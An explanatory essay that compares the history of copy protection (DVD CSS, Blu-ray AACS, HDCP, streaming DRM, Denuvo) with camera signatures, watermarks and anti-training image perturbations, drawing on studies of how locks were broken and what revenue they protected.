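# What the Record of Copy Protection Predicts for Camera Provenance and Anti-Training Marks

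## Locks, signatures, watermarks and perturbations

Digital films, music and photographs are easy to copy and alter. For about thirty years publishers have used technical means to control what people do with them, and camera makers, AI companies and artists have more recently added their own. There are four main kinds. A lock, better known as copy protection or digital rights management (DRM), limits how a buyer can copy or use a work. A signature ties a file to the person or device that signed it. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that software can detect. A protective perturbation is a pattern of small changes to an image that is meant to make an AI model learn the wrong thing from it.

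During the 2024 US elections, the news agency Agence France-Presse tested a way of certifying its photographs (AFP, 2025). A prototype Nikon camera signed each photograph at the moment of capture. The agency stored the signed original on a secure server, edited and captioned a copy, and hid a watermark from the company IMATAG in that copy before sending it to clients. Anyone who finds the picture online can decode the watermark with a browser plugin and compare the picture with the original. AFP (2025) calls the watermark tamper-proof but doesn't mention any attempt to remove it.

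Suppose a client then displays the picture in a program that blocks screenshots, which is a common kind of lock. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on the messaging app Signal's blog, explains how the app's developers borrowed this lock from the film industry to keep private chats out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that photographs the screen every few seconds. They set a DRM flag on the chat window, and Windows then returns a blank screenshot. The flag covers only one computer, so the other person in the chat can still take a screenshot, and it can interfere with the screen readers that blind people use.

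Finally, suppose the photographer runs another copy through Glaze or Nightshade, two programs that add perturbations to artists' images, before posting it on a portfolio site. The copy looks much the same to a person, but a model trained on it should learn incorrect information about the photographer's style or what the picture shows.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Signatures rely on cryptography, starting with the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, requires that nobody be able to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output. Changing one pixel of a photograph changes its hash completely. C2PA, the industry coalition behind the Content Credentials standard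 for signed photographs, compares a file and its signed record to two puzzle pieces that no longer fit together after any alteration.

A hash alone proves little, since anyone who alters the photograph can also compute a new hash. The signer therefore uses two mathematically related numbers, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. To sign a photograph, a camera computes the photograph's hash, transforms it with the private key and attaches the result, called a digital signature. To check the signature, a reader's software computes the hash of the photograph it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.

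RSA, the oldest of the three families of signature algorithm in NIST's 2023 standard, can be shown with small numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the private key 7, and the hash 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. A forger who wants the private key has to split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11, which takes a second. Real systems, which also pad the hash before signing it, use numbers of more than six hundred digits, and splitting those is far beyond any computer known to exist. But NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a signature algorithm from a later NIST standard that is designed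 to resist one. In December 2026, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026) reported a warning from US agencies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though without posing an immediate and widespread threat.

Anybody can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, to use NIST's example, and the signature will still verify. Certificates address this problem. A certificate is a short document in which a trusted organisation, called a certification authority, states that a public key belongs to a particular owner. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, and software that checks photographs keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. If a private key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, declaring that it should no longer be trusted. The system still depends on keeping private keys secret, and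 NIST points out that an implementation can follow its standard exactly and still be insecure.

Under the C2PA standard, the camera or editing program signs a manifest, a bundle of statements about where the file came from and what happened to it, together with the file's hash. If the photographer in the example adds a perturbation after signing, the changed pixels break the match between file and manifest just as a malicious edit would, unless the editing program records the change and signs again. One solution is to keep an untouched original, as AFP did. Apple (2026) took a similar approach with Apple Reference Image, an optional feature of the iPhone 18 Pro. The sensor signs its data, Apple's servers develop the data into a picture that nobody can edit, and the user can set it beside the finished photograph. Apple also announced support for SynthID, an invisible watermark. Gizmodo reported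 that Google uses SynthID across its generative AI products and OpenAI uses it for images from ChatGPT.

### Provenance and truth

Signed records of this kind establish a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people or programs did to it, but C2PA is explicit that they do not establish that the picture is true. A genuine camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen that shows a fake, a trick known as recapture. In both cases the signature is valid and the file has not changed since the shutter closed.

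The signer's statements may be false. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, studied how such marks fail. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, they stress that a manifest can pass every check and still contain arbitrary statements. The checks show only that nobody has altered the statements since the signer made them, so a reader who accepts the picture is trusting the signer.

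Even an accurate provenance record can mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real photograph, makes a trivial change to it with an AI editing tool, and lets the tool correctly record that AI modified the image. A checker that reports only "AI-modified" will cast doubt on a real event, although nobody has forged or removed anything. They propose showing the reader which part of the picture changed, ideally next to the original.

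### How an image reaches an AI model

A perturbation, unlike a signature, has no human reader. Its target is a process with several stages.

The builder of an image model first collects images and their captions using crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically. LAION-5B, a public dataset from 2022, lists links to more than five billion such pairs. Filtering software then removes duplicates, very small images, pictures that do not match their captions, and anything else the builder does not want. In preprocessing, programs resize and crop the remaining images to make them uniform, and often compress each one into a smaller set of numbers. To train the common type of image generator, a program adds random noise to each picture and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model can predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The trained model can then start from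 pure noise and a caption and produce a new image.

Fine-tuning comes last, and someone other than the model's developer often does it. They continue training a finished model on a few images, sometimes fewer than ten, so that it learns one face, one object or one artist's style. This doesn't require a data centre. A perturbation has its best chance of protecting an artist from imitation at this stage, because every image in a small set may carry one, while a single artist's work is a tiny fraction of a set of billions.

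The four marks act at different stages of this process. A lock works at collection, by denying the crawler a copy. A signature cannot stop the crawler, but C2PA leaves room in the signed manifest to record whether the creator allows AI training. That request has effect only if the builder reads it and chooses to comply. A watermark is useful in filtering, where a builder who wants human-made pictures can discard those that carry an AI company's signal. A perturbation does nothing until training or fine-tuning, so it has to survive the resizing and compression that come before. Training-data integrity is the degree to which a training set contains what its builder believes it contains. A working watermark raises it, while a working perturbation deliberately lowers it.

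### Removal, forgery and being ignored

A mark can fail in three ways. Removal gets rid of the mark, or its effect, and leaves a usable work. It isn't always hostile, since some social media sites strip the metadata, including the manifest, from every picture users upload. Forgery puts a mark where it does not belong, such as a camera's signature on an AI-generated image or an AI company's watermark on a real photograph. A mark is ignored when it is present and correct but nobody acts on it. Young and colleagues found that platforms display Content Credentials in vastly different ways, which leaves readers unsure what they are looking at. They also list attacks that overload or disable the checking service, with much the same result for the reader. A perturbation does not rely on anyone acting on it, but it fails in a comparable way when the model is not sensitive to it.

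| Mark | What it protects | Who holds the marked object | Who would attack it | Failure that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The publisher's control over copying and use | The buyer, along with a device that can open the lock | Buyers, and people who want to distribute copies | Removal |
| Signature | The link between a file and its signer | Anyone may hold the file; the camera's owner holds the signing device | Someone who wants a false picture to pass as a real one | Forgery, then being ignored |
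| Watermark | A label or pointer that should stay with the content | Anyone who has the file | Someone hiding the use of AI, or discrediting a real picture | Removal for a label on AI output; forgery for a mark of origin |
| Perturbation | An artist's style or images, against use in training | Anyone who downloads the image, including the model builder | A model builder, or a person fine-tuning on one artist | Removal |

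A lock on a film fails completely once an attacker removes it, because the film then plays anywhere and the attacker can give copies to people who never had to break the lock. This is hard for the publisher to prevent. Paying customers must be able to watch the film, so the players in their homes have to contain whatever opens the lock. People broke the locks on both DVD and Blu-ray discs by finding it there. Lawyers call removing a lock circumvention, and in many countries it is unlawful in itself.

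A perturbation is in much the same position. Someone who wants to train on the image already has a copy, can take as long as they like to process it, and needs only one method of purification (processing that weakens or removes the perturbation). The artist cannot recall copies already online to strengthen them.

Someone who strips the signature from a photograph, by contrast, gets an unsigned photograph, like billions already on the web. This harms the photographer who wanted credit and the reader who would have checked the signature, but it does not make a false picture look genuine. To do that, the attacker needs a valid signature on the false picture, and the signed file doesn't help because the public key that comes with it can check signatures but not make them. Forgery also has higher stakes for the defender. *Reject and Report* (2026), a proposal for image watermarks that expose attempted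 forgeries, argues that a provenance scheme is only as trustworthy as it is resistant to forgery, since a genuine image no longer proves anything once forgeries are possible.

Watermarks can be removed and forged. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports tests of four research watermarks for AI-generated images, scored by the chance that a detector ranks a marked image above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. After a removal attack, the score fell below 0.1, so the detector nearly always rated the cleaned images as less likely to carry the mark than unmarked ones. After a forgery attack, which needed only one leaked watermarked image, the score was near 1, so the detector nearly always rated the fakes as more likely to carry the mark than unmarked images. These were academic designs, and the results may not apply to SynthID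 or AFP's mark.

The contrast between locks and signatures is less clear than the table suggests, because a signing camera, like a DVD player, is in the hands of someone who may want to cheat. Young and colleagues note that on most computers the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can prevent a key from being copied off the machine, but it does much less to prevent the wrong program from using the key on that machine. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results unless the signing happens in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the chip. Phones are better placed because Android and iOS can detect a modified system and report it in a signed statement, known as attestation.

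Removing credentials may also become harmful. Young and colleagues expect that people may grow more sceptical of pictures without credentials as credentials become common. C2PA does not want a two-tier system, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust such pictures, then explains that signing is optional. If readers do come to expect a signature, people will be able to discredit a true photograph by stripping its signature.

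Publishers have three decades of experience with marked objects held by people who want to remove the marks. That experience seems to apply almost directly to perturbations. It applies to a camera's signature at least to the extent that the camera is a locked box its owner can open. Watermarks fall between the two. Which lessons carry over to each mark, and where the comparison fails, depends on how the old locks failed and what they achieved before they did.

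## Why copy protection was broken

In 2002 four Microsoft researchers, Biddle, England and colleagues, explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why they expected copies of mass-market films, music and software to leak despite any lock. They used "darknet", which now usually refers to hidden websites, for all the ways people pass copies to one another, from file-sharing networks to discs and passwords handed between friends. Later locks are a fair test of this argument because the designers knew how earlier locks had failed and tried to do better.

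### The darknet argument

The argument assumes that some recipients of a widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy, that people will copy works that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link these people. If all three assumptions hold, one person who gets past a lock can supply everyone else, so a stronger lock does little more than delay that first person.

The assumption that some buyer will always succeed is a modest one. Suppose only one buyer in 100,000 has the skill and patience to extract a film. A film that sells a million copies reaches about ten such buyers, and the publisher needs all ten to fail. Biddle and colleagues also counted works that leak before anyone applies a lock to them.

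Biddle and colleagues based their claim that people will copy on the history of copying. Until the mid-1990s friends swapped cassettes and floppy disks, and a copy could take weeks to arrive. By 1998 web servers held large collections of music files, but rightsholders could find each server's owner and used legal letters to close the servers. Napster, which started in 1999, left the music on its users' computers but kept a central index, and a court order against the index brought down the service. Its successor, Gnutella, had no centre, but most users downloaded without sharing, so a tiny fraction of machines supplied most of the files and lawyers could go after those. Biddle and colleagues thought that even a complete legal victory over such networks would only send people back to sharing among friends, this time with large hard disks and the internet. A few enthusiasts who belonged to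 several circles would then carry popular works between them.

Slow connections limited the sharing of films in 2002, when most users still had 56-kilobit modems. At that speed, a film compressed to 700 megabytes takes about 28 hours to download. Biddle and colleagues expected only determined or very price-conscious people to bother while a rental cost a few dollars. Over a 100-megabit connection, the same file takes about a minute.

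Experience with real copy protection also shows that the buyer's device must hold the key and that another machine can record whatever a person can see or hear. Attackers can search the device for the key, and if they can't find it, they can record the output instead.

### DVD and the class break

Film companies protected DVDs from about 1996 with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film and relies on keys inside every licensed player. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian programmer, and two others who are still anonymous released DeCSS, a free program that decrypts the discs. Until then, free operating systems such as Linux could not play encrypted DVDs. Court cases followed in Norway and the United States.

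DeCSS is the standard example of a class break, in which one discovered weakness defeats every device or file of the same design. One group worked out how to break CSS, and everyone else could run its program. Biddle and colleagues called this kind of failure "break once, break everywhere" and distinguished it from a better design, in which what an attacker learns by breaking one player is useless against the next.

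Several choices made CSS easy to break and impossible to repair. Its designers kept the cipher secret instead of publishing it for outside cryptographers to criticise. They also used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a computer testing a million a second can try them all in 13 days. Above all, CSS had no way to withdraw a key. New films had to play on the millions of players people already owned, so a program that could open old discs could open new ones too.

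Knowledge of the break also spread much as the darknet argument predicts. Copies of the code appeared on websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such a program. The timing supports the rest of the argument. Biddle and colleagues noted that DVD encryption was broken very soon after better compression, bigger disks and faster connections made it practical to share video. Other protection systems of the period lasted for months or years, but they covered works that few people wanted or that anyone could get unprotected elsewhere.

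### Blu-ray and keys that could be revoked

The designers of the next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), assumed that attackers would break some players. AACS covered Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD, and the first protected discs went on sale in April 2006. It used a public, well-studied cipher with 128-bit keys, which no computer can find by guessing. Each film has its own title key, which is stored on the disc in encrypted form, and approved players decrypt it with their built-in device keys. If a player's device keys leak, the central authority puts them on a blacklist, and factories press new discs that those keys cannot open. In *More AACS Cracking* (Schneier on Security, 2007), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that both formats expected breaks and had ways to recover security for future films. He thought the interesting question was how well the recovery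 would work.

Attackers looked for the keys instead of trying to break the cipher. Some approved players were programs for ordinary computers, and the owner of a computer can inspect whatever a program keeps in memory. By January 2007 hobbyists were circulating title keys for individual films. In February one of them published a processing key, an intermediate key that gave access to every Blu-ray and HD DVD disc then on sale.

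The authority announced in April that it had revoked the keys of two software players, so their owners had to install an update to watch new films. The authority could issue new keys quickly, but the makers of the players needed months to restructure their programs so that the new keys would be harder to find, according to *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. The licence also entitled player manufacturers to ninety days' notice before the authority revoked their keys.

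The first discs to carry the blacklist were due in shops on 22 May 2007. Customers who obtained them a few days early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. On 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying software to open the new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player some time before and kept it secret until the authority had revoked all the others. The authority could identify and blacklist that key as well, but another ninety days' notice would delay this until mid-August. On 23 May, someone publicly posted a new processing key.

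Later versions of the AACS keys varied in how long they lasted. Discs with a new version came out on 6 April 2008, and attackers had broken it by 11 April. They broke the version released on 26 August the same day. Two versions from September and October 2008 lasted about six months, until spring 2009. AACS therefore did better than CSS, which never recovered from its first break, but attackers largely determined how long each new version of AACS protected discs.

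### The limits of revocation

Revoking a leaked key protects only discs made afterwards. The authority cannot change existing discs, so the key still opens any disc it opened before. An unencrypted copy posted online needs no key. Like existing discs, images that an artist has already posted with a protective perturbation cannot be changed.

The authority also has to know which player's keys leaked, and even then it may do better not to revoke them. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Game Theory of Blacklisting* (2007) describes an attacker who has secretly extracted one player's keys and uses them to publish title keys for a few films each week. If the authority identifies the player and blacklists its keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep them secret and can publish them, which lets anyone decrypt every disc released so far. If it does nothing, only a few films leak each week. An attacker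 who understands this will publish title keys just slowly enough that revocation would do more harm than good.

Princeton CITP's *AACS: Modeling the Battle* turned the contest into a simple model. It starts with the extra revenue that perfect protection would bring to a film. That revenue is highest on release and then fades, with most of it arriving in the first L days. Attackers need C days on average to break into a new player. Under the best strategies for both sides, the studio keeps roughly this share of the extra revenue:

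C / (C + L)

The formula is easiest to understand for an attacker who uses every break immediately. Sales that depend on protection decline at a rate of 1/L a day, and breaks arrive at a rate of 1/C a day. The chance that a given sale comes before the next break is 1/L divided by the sum of 1/L and 1/C, which simplifies to C/(C+L). The share is about the same for a cleverer attacker who holds each break back until enough new discs have come out to make it worth using, as SlySoft appears to have done.

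If attackers need one month to break a player and a film earns most of its money in three months, the studio keeps a quarter of the extra revenue. If attackers need six months, as they did with the versions from autumn 2008, it keeps two thirds. Princeton CITP had no good data for either number but guessed that breaks would take weeks and that films would sell for months, which would be bad for the studios. The model also overstates how well AACS works, because it assumes the authority can blacklist a player as soon as an attacker uses it. In practice, attackers also had at least the ninety days' notice and the time needed to press and ship new discs.

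Under the model, copy protection that people can break is still useful if players are hard to open, replacements are quick, and the work loses its value fast. The designers of streaming protection improved on the first two conditions.

### The HDCP master key

A film also needs protection on the cable to the television, after the player has decrypted it. Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts the signal and lets each device check that the other has a licence. Each device has a private key and a public key, and sends the public key to the other device. A central authority calculates the private key from the public key and a single secret master key.

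A simplified version shows how two devices with no previous contact can compute the same secret. Suppose the master key is 9, a player's public key is 3 and a television's public key is 5. The authority multiplies each public key by 9, so the private keys are 27 and 45. The player multiplies its private key by the television's public key, 27 × 5, and gets 135. The television multiplies 45 × 3 and also gets 135. They can now encrypt the film with a number that was never sent over the cable. A device with an invented private key would have computed a different number.

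Anyone who opens the player in the toy example and finds 3 and 27 can divide 27 by 3 to recover the master key. The real system used far more numbers, so the keys from one device were not enough, but Crosby and colleagues showed in 2001 that a modest number of key pairs would suffice.

In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online. News of the leak broke on 14 September, and Intel confirmed on 16 September that the key was genuine, as Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reported. The public did not know who had posted the key or how they had obtained it. Before Intel's confirmation, the computer scientist Ed Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that such a leak would destroy both of HDCP's functions. An eavesdropper could work out the keys of any two devices and decrypt the signal between them, and an unlicensed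 manufacturer could make devices that passed as licensed. Blacklisting could not fix this, because anyone with the master key could generate new valid keys faster than the authority could revoke them.

The leak of the HDCP master key did less damage in practice than it could have in theory. In a CNET article that CBS News republished as *Intel: Leaked Copy Protection Code is Genuine*, an Intel spokesman said that anyone wanting to use the key would have to build it into a chip, which was difficult and costly, and that the law offered remedies against whoever did. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) quoted a similar view. Anyone could run DeCSS, which was software, but an HDCP copying device needed special hardware, so the likelier threat was a black market in such devices. The need for hardware also helps explain why HDCP survived for nine years after researchers published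 its weakness. Another reason is probably that pirates didn't need to break HDCP, since decrypting the disc gave them the film as a compact file, while a recording from the cable is uncompressed and enormous.

The first version of HDCP relied on its own unusual mathematics. The second moved to standard encryption, according to Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012), though the blog's author still expected to find bugs in it. Intel's designers had learned the same lesson from the first version that the designers of AACS had learned from CSS.

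### Software and hardware protection in streaming

Streaming services don't sell discs, so they can require a check every time a customer presses play. The two best-known protection systems, Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady, both sort devices into grades. Widevine's lowest level, L3, protects the film with software alone. At its highest level, L1, all decryption and video processing happens inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the device cannot inspect. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) explains that only L1 devices receive high-definition and ultra-high-definition video, and that a tampered-with phone may drop to L3. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023) adds that Widevine's protected components on L1 devices must be part of the chain of trust that starts when the device is switched on, in which each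 piece of software checks the next before running it.

This arrangement addresses the weakness in Blu-ray's protection. In 2007, a key taken from a program on a home computer decrypted the same high-definition film as a key from an expensive player. Under Widevine, a break in the software version yields only a lower-quality picture. PlayReady has two comparable levels, and Microsoft's *Product Overview* describes the upper one, SL3000, as strong enough for premium Hollywood films. According to Microsoft's *PlayReady DRM*, the hardware protects the decrypted video as well as the keys, so an attacker can no longer get either by reading the computer's memory.

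Streaming companies can also replace weak software much faster than a factory can replace discs. *DRM Announcements*, published by the copy-protection supplier Axinom, gave the schedule for one replacement of the Widevine component in web browsers. The new component reached ordinary Chrome users from 28 October 2025, and all earlier versions were to stop working twelve weeks later, on 20 January 2026. The notice period under AACS is about as long, but revoking a browser component has a much wider effect. A blacklist on a new Blu-ray disc protects that disc, whereas a browser with a revoked component can no longer open anything that depends on it, including films that have been in the catalogue for years. Revocation does not affect copies that people have already made.

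None of this has kept films off pirate sites. In April 2025 TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* reported that video protected by Widevine ends up there "almost without exception". Three months later an anonymous account published certificates for both the software and hardware levels of PlayReady on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. Such certificates could allow pirates to decrypt video as if they had an approved device. Microsoft had the hardware-level (SL3000) certificates removed, and in *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* TorrentFreak took the removal as confirmation that they were real. But the takedown notice did not mention the software-level certificates, which stayed online. Amazon suspended the accounts of customers who used leaked certificates on Prime Video.

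No disc publisher could have responded as Amazon did, because studios can't see who copies a DVD at home, whereas anyone copying a stream has to log in first. Hardware protection made breaks rarer and harder, and accounts made them riskier. But under the darknet argument one break per film is enough, and with thousands of films and many kinds of device, somebody usually manages it.

### Recording the picture

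Even if the keys had been perfectly protected, people could still have copied the picture itself. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that in 2002 a subscriber to cable or satellite television could share programmes after spending about $100 on a card that recorded the video signal. The subscriber did not have to break any encryption.

Designers have closed such gaps one at a time. HDCP was meant to stop people from recording video from the cable. In July 2006, before anyone had published a key for Blu-ray, researchers found that some approved software players let users take perfect screenshots of a film. In theory, a program could have captured every frame this way. The players' makers fixed this in later versions. The screenshot block that Signal borrowed closes the same gap on Windows.

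The last way to copy a film is to record it off the screen, and a lock that stopped a camera from doing this would also have to stop the viewer from seeing the film. The recording looks worse than the original, so a publisher who closes every other route still has a better copy to sell. How much that matters depends on what quality people will accept. Recapture uses the same method against signing cameras, by photographing an image that is already on display.

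### Systems that escape a premise

The darknet argument applies to works that thousands or millions of strangers receive. Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, because a small group of known people may include nobody who is both able and willing to leak. They also thought companies were a safer market than households, since most companies try to stay within the law and police their own networks.

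Protection can also last if copies don't spread easily. Biddle and colleagues conceded that if people share only within small, isolated groups, even a lock that is open to a class break is highly effective, because every group needs its own expert or its own copy of the expert's tool. They wanted someone to measure how fast works spread through real networks, since most cases lie between perfect isolation and instant sharing. The internet has since moved most people closer to instant sharing.

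Broadcasters can limit how much of their system a single break defeats. A satellite company may have to send the same key to millions of homes, so one leaked key works for all of them. A cable company can more cheaply send different signals to different groups of customers, so each leaked key is worth less. Giving every player its own keys helps for the same reason, unless the same method extracts the keys from every player of that model.

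Programs, including games, are the strongest case against the claim that all copy protection fails. Recording the screen can copy a film, but it can't copy a game, because the recording only shows somebody playing it. Biddle and colleagues also thought it easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, whereas a film player also has to hide secrets. They nonetheless observed that attackers had broken every such scheme in use by 2002. Games consoles are easier to protect, since one company designs the hardware, writes the operating system, decides which software will run, and can refuse online play to modified machines. A game that runs partly on the company's servers is harder still to copy, because an attacker who takes the console apart finds only the part of the game that was sent to it. Film studios can't withhold part of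 the work in this way, because a customer who has watched a film to the end has received all of it.

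## What copy protection achieved before it was broken

Attackers have broken almost all the copy protection that publishers have put on films, but protection is still worthwhile for a publisher if it brings in more money than it costs. If a game earns nearly all its income in its first three months, protection that lasts four months is worth about as much to the publisher as protection that is never broken. The Princeton model of Blu-ray relied on guesses, but there are now estimates for computer games.

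### A lock meant to last for weeks

The estimates concern Denuvo, an anti-tampering program that many large publishers have added to their PC games since 2014. It ties a game to the buyer's computer, checks that computer repeatedly while the game runs, and disguises parts of the game's code to make the checks hard to find and remove. Denuvo's sales director, Elmar Fischer, has said the program's purpose is to protect initial sales. Kaczmarek (2019), in a University of Richmond law and technology journal, noted that Denuvo only has to work for a few weeks.

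Denuvo's copy protection for games has often held for weeks or longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers needed about a month to defeat the first version, which was almost unheard of then. An upgraded version lasted about a year and a half. In 2017 cracks on the day of release became normal again, until another upgrade restored a delay of weeks or months. Between 2020 and 2025 apparently only two crackers were working on Denuvo, and most protected games remained uncracked. Each game needed its own crack, so cracking one game did not crack the next.

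### What a crack costs the publisher

It's hard to measure how much money such a delay is worth. If crackers prefer popular games, cracked games may sell better than uncracked ones even though piracy hurts their sales. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to avoid this problem in a study of 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He could not predict which games crackers would defeat quickly. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reported that neither price nor user ratings explained the timing, and TechSpot added that popularity and genre didn't either. If the timing is close to random, the revenue of games still uncracked in a given week is a rough estimate of what the cracked games would have earned without the crack.

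Volckmann also lacked sales figures, because publishers rarely release them. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he estimated relative sales from the number of new user reviews on Steam and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing.

He estimated that a game cracked in its first week loses about 20% of its total revenue. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reported that he put the loss at about 5% for a crack after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve. TechSpot reported that Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue on average across all the games.

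These figures are consistent if games earn most of their revenue early. According to KitGuru, a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week that followed, so the total loss is 19% of whatever the game had still to earn. If a crack after six weeks costs 5% of total revenue, about a quarter of the revenue was still to come (5/19, or 26%). If revenue shrinks steadily at this rate, it halves about every three weeks. After twelve weeks, about 7% is left to earn, and a crack costs little more than 1% of the total.

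The same arithmetic gives a value for L, one of the numbers missing from the Princeton formula C/(C+L). L is about four and a half weeks, the time in which these games earn most of their money. By that formula, copy protection that takes a month to break keeps about half of the extra revenue, and protection that takes six months keeps about 85%.

### How far to trust the estimate

The 20% figure is the least certain. An anonymous reader, in a forum thread titled *But removing Denuvo DRM after 12 weeks*, counted at most 18 games cracked within two weeks and objected that Volckmann had extended the trend from those games back to the first days. The reader added that Volckmann acknowledged that new reviews exaggerate the fall in revenue, and that the method gives reviews from countries with low prices and high piracy the same weight as any others. Nobody has checked this account, but the worry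 about small numbers is reasonable for a study of 86 games.

Volckmann's method also assumes that the timing of a crack is effectively random. He tested the characteristics he could measure, but crackers may respond to something else, such as the excitement around a release. A heavily advertised game that disappoints its buyers might attract crackers early and also lose sales quickly because of the disappointment, and the method would wrongly attribute those lost sales to the crack.

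Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure the profit from using Denuvo, because Volckmann compared Denuvo games that had been cracked with Denuvo games that had not. People who refuse to buy anything with Denuvo are missing from the sales of both groups. RSM's *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet* mentions research at the Rotterdam School of Management suggesting that games with Denuvo receive worse ratings, though a bad rating may be a protest by somebody who bought the game anyway. Players also complain that Denuvo slows games down, which the company denies.

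McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, describes Denuvo as a subscription that costs the publisher more the longer it stays in a game, which is why many publishers quietly remove it a couple of months after launch. KitGuru thought most waited about a year. Volckmann advised removing it after three months, when it protects almost no revenue but still annoys customers.

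### Denuvo in 2025 and 2026

Denuvo's long run of success ended shortly after Volckmann's study appeared. In December 2025 a group of programmers demonstrated a bypass that leaves the game's code almost untouched. It runs underneath Windows and intercepts Denuvo's checks. Denuvo runs as an ordinary program, so it has little chance of detecting the bypass. This was close to a class break, because the same approach worked on one game after another. Pirates had a working copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release, and in April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that every single-player game protected by Denuvo had been cracked or bypassed. The publisher 2K Games and Denuvo reportedly responded by requiring players to go online every 14 days.

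Early versions of the bypass required pirates to switch off most of Windows' low-level security features and give a stranger's software control of the whole computer. Some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry it until a later version required less.

An ordinary crack, which removes Denuvo from the game, has no such drawback. Flores reported in *For The First Time, A Denuvo Game From 2026* that *Resident Evil Requiem* had one 41 days after launch. Volckmann's estimates roughly suggest that the game would have lost about 5% of its revenue to the week-six crack if nobody had been willing to use the bypass, and about 20% if the bypass had been as attractive as a crack. The true figure probably lies between the two, depending on how many pirates accepted the bypass's risk.

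Ordinary cracks also became more common. Notebookcheck reported that at least six older games lost their protection within two days in early September 2026. These cracks probably cost the publishers little, since none of the games had come out that year. The crack of *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* was more serious for its publisher. The journalist Jowi Morales reported that a cracked copy leaked days before the game went on sale.

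Denuvo then filed a lawsuit in California against a cracker known as voices38, whose identity it did not yet know, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). The cracker replied online that everything would "continue as normal". A separate group that had published bypasses closed after the lawsuit, according to Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, but cracks continued to appear.

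### Music without locks

Record companies at first sold downloads with DRM, which limited where buyers could play a song and whether they could share it. The four largest companies dropped DRM at different times in the late 2000s. Each time one did, its albums could be compared with the other companies' albums to separate the effect of removing DRM from changes in the whole market.

Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this comparison and found that removing DRM increased digital sales by 10%. Albums that sold few copies gained 30%, while the top sellers gained nothing. According to TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?*, which covered an earlier draft, older albums with sales below 25,000 gained 41%, and the overall effect remained after Zhang allowed for genre, release date and the seasons. According to Copyright Evidence's *Zhang (2012)*, Zhang's explanation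 is that sharing helps people discover little-known music, while famous artists don't need that help. Some of the gain could have come from buyers who switched from a label that still used DRM, in which case the industry as a whole gained less than 10%.

Zhang's and Volckmann's results seem to conflict because they studied copy protection in very different circumstances. Anyone who wanted a song without DRM could already copy it from a CD or download it illegally, so DRM on paid downloads inconvenienced customers and did almost nothing to prevent piracy. But while Denuvo remains unbroken on a new game, there is no unprotected copy to pirate. Both studies give reasons not to protect older works. Volckmann found little reason to keep protecting a game after three months, and in Zhang's data, old, slow-selling albums gained the most from losing their protection. Zhang cautioned that the results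 might not apply outside music.

Some people conclude from music and games that convenient legal services reduced piracy more than locks did. *What Happened to Video Game Piracy?*, an opinion column in a computing magazine, describes how games have thrived despite piracy, while file-sharing forced the record companies to shrink and restructure. PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016) reported that the PC games market had grown from $18.6 billion to $30 billion a year since 2012, although people illegally downloaded an estimated 2.4 billion games in 2014.

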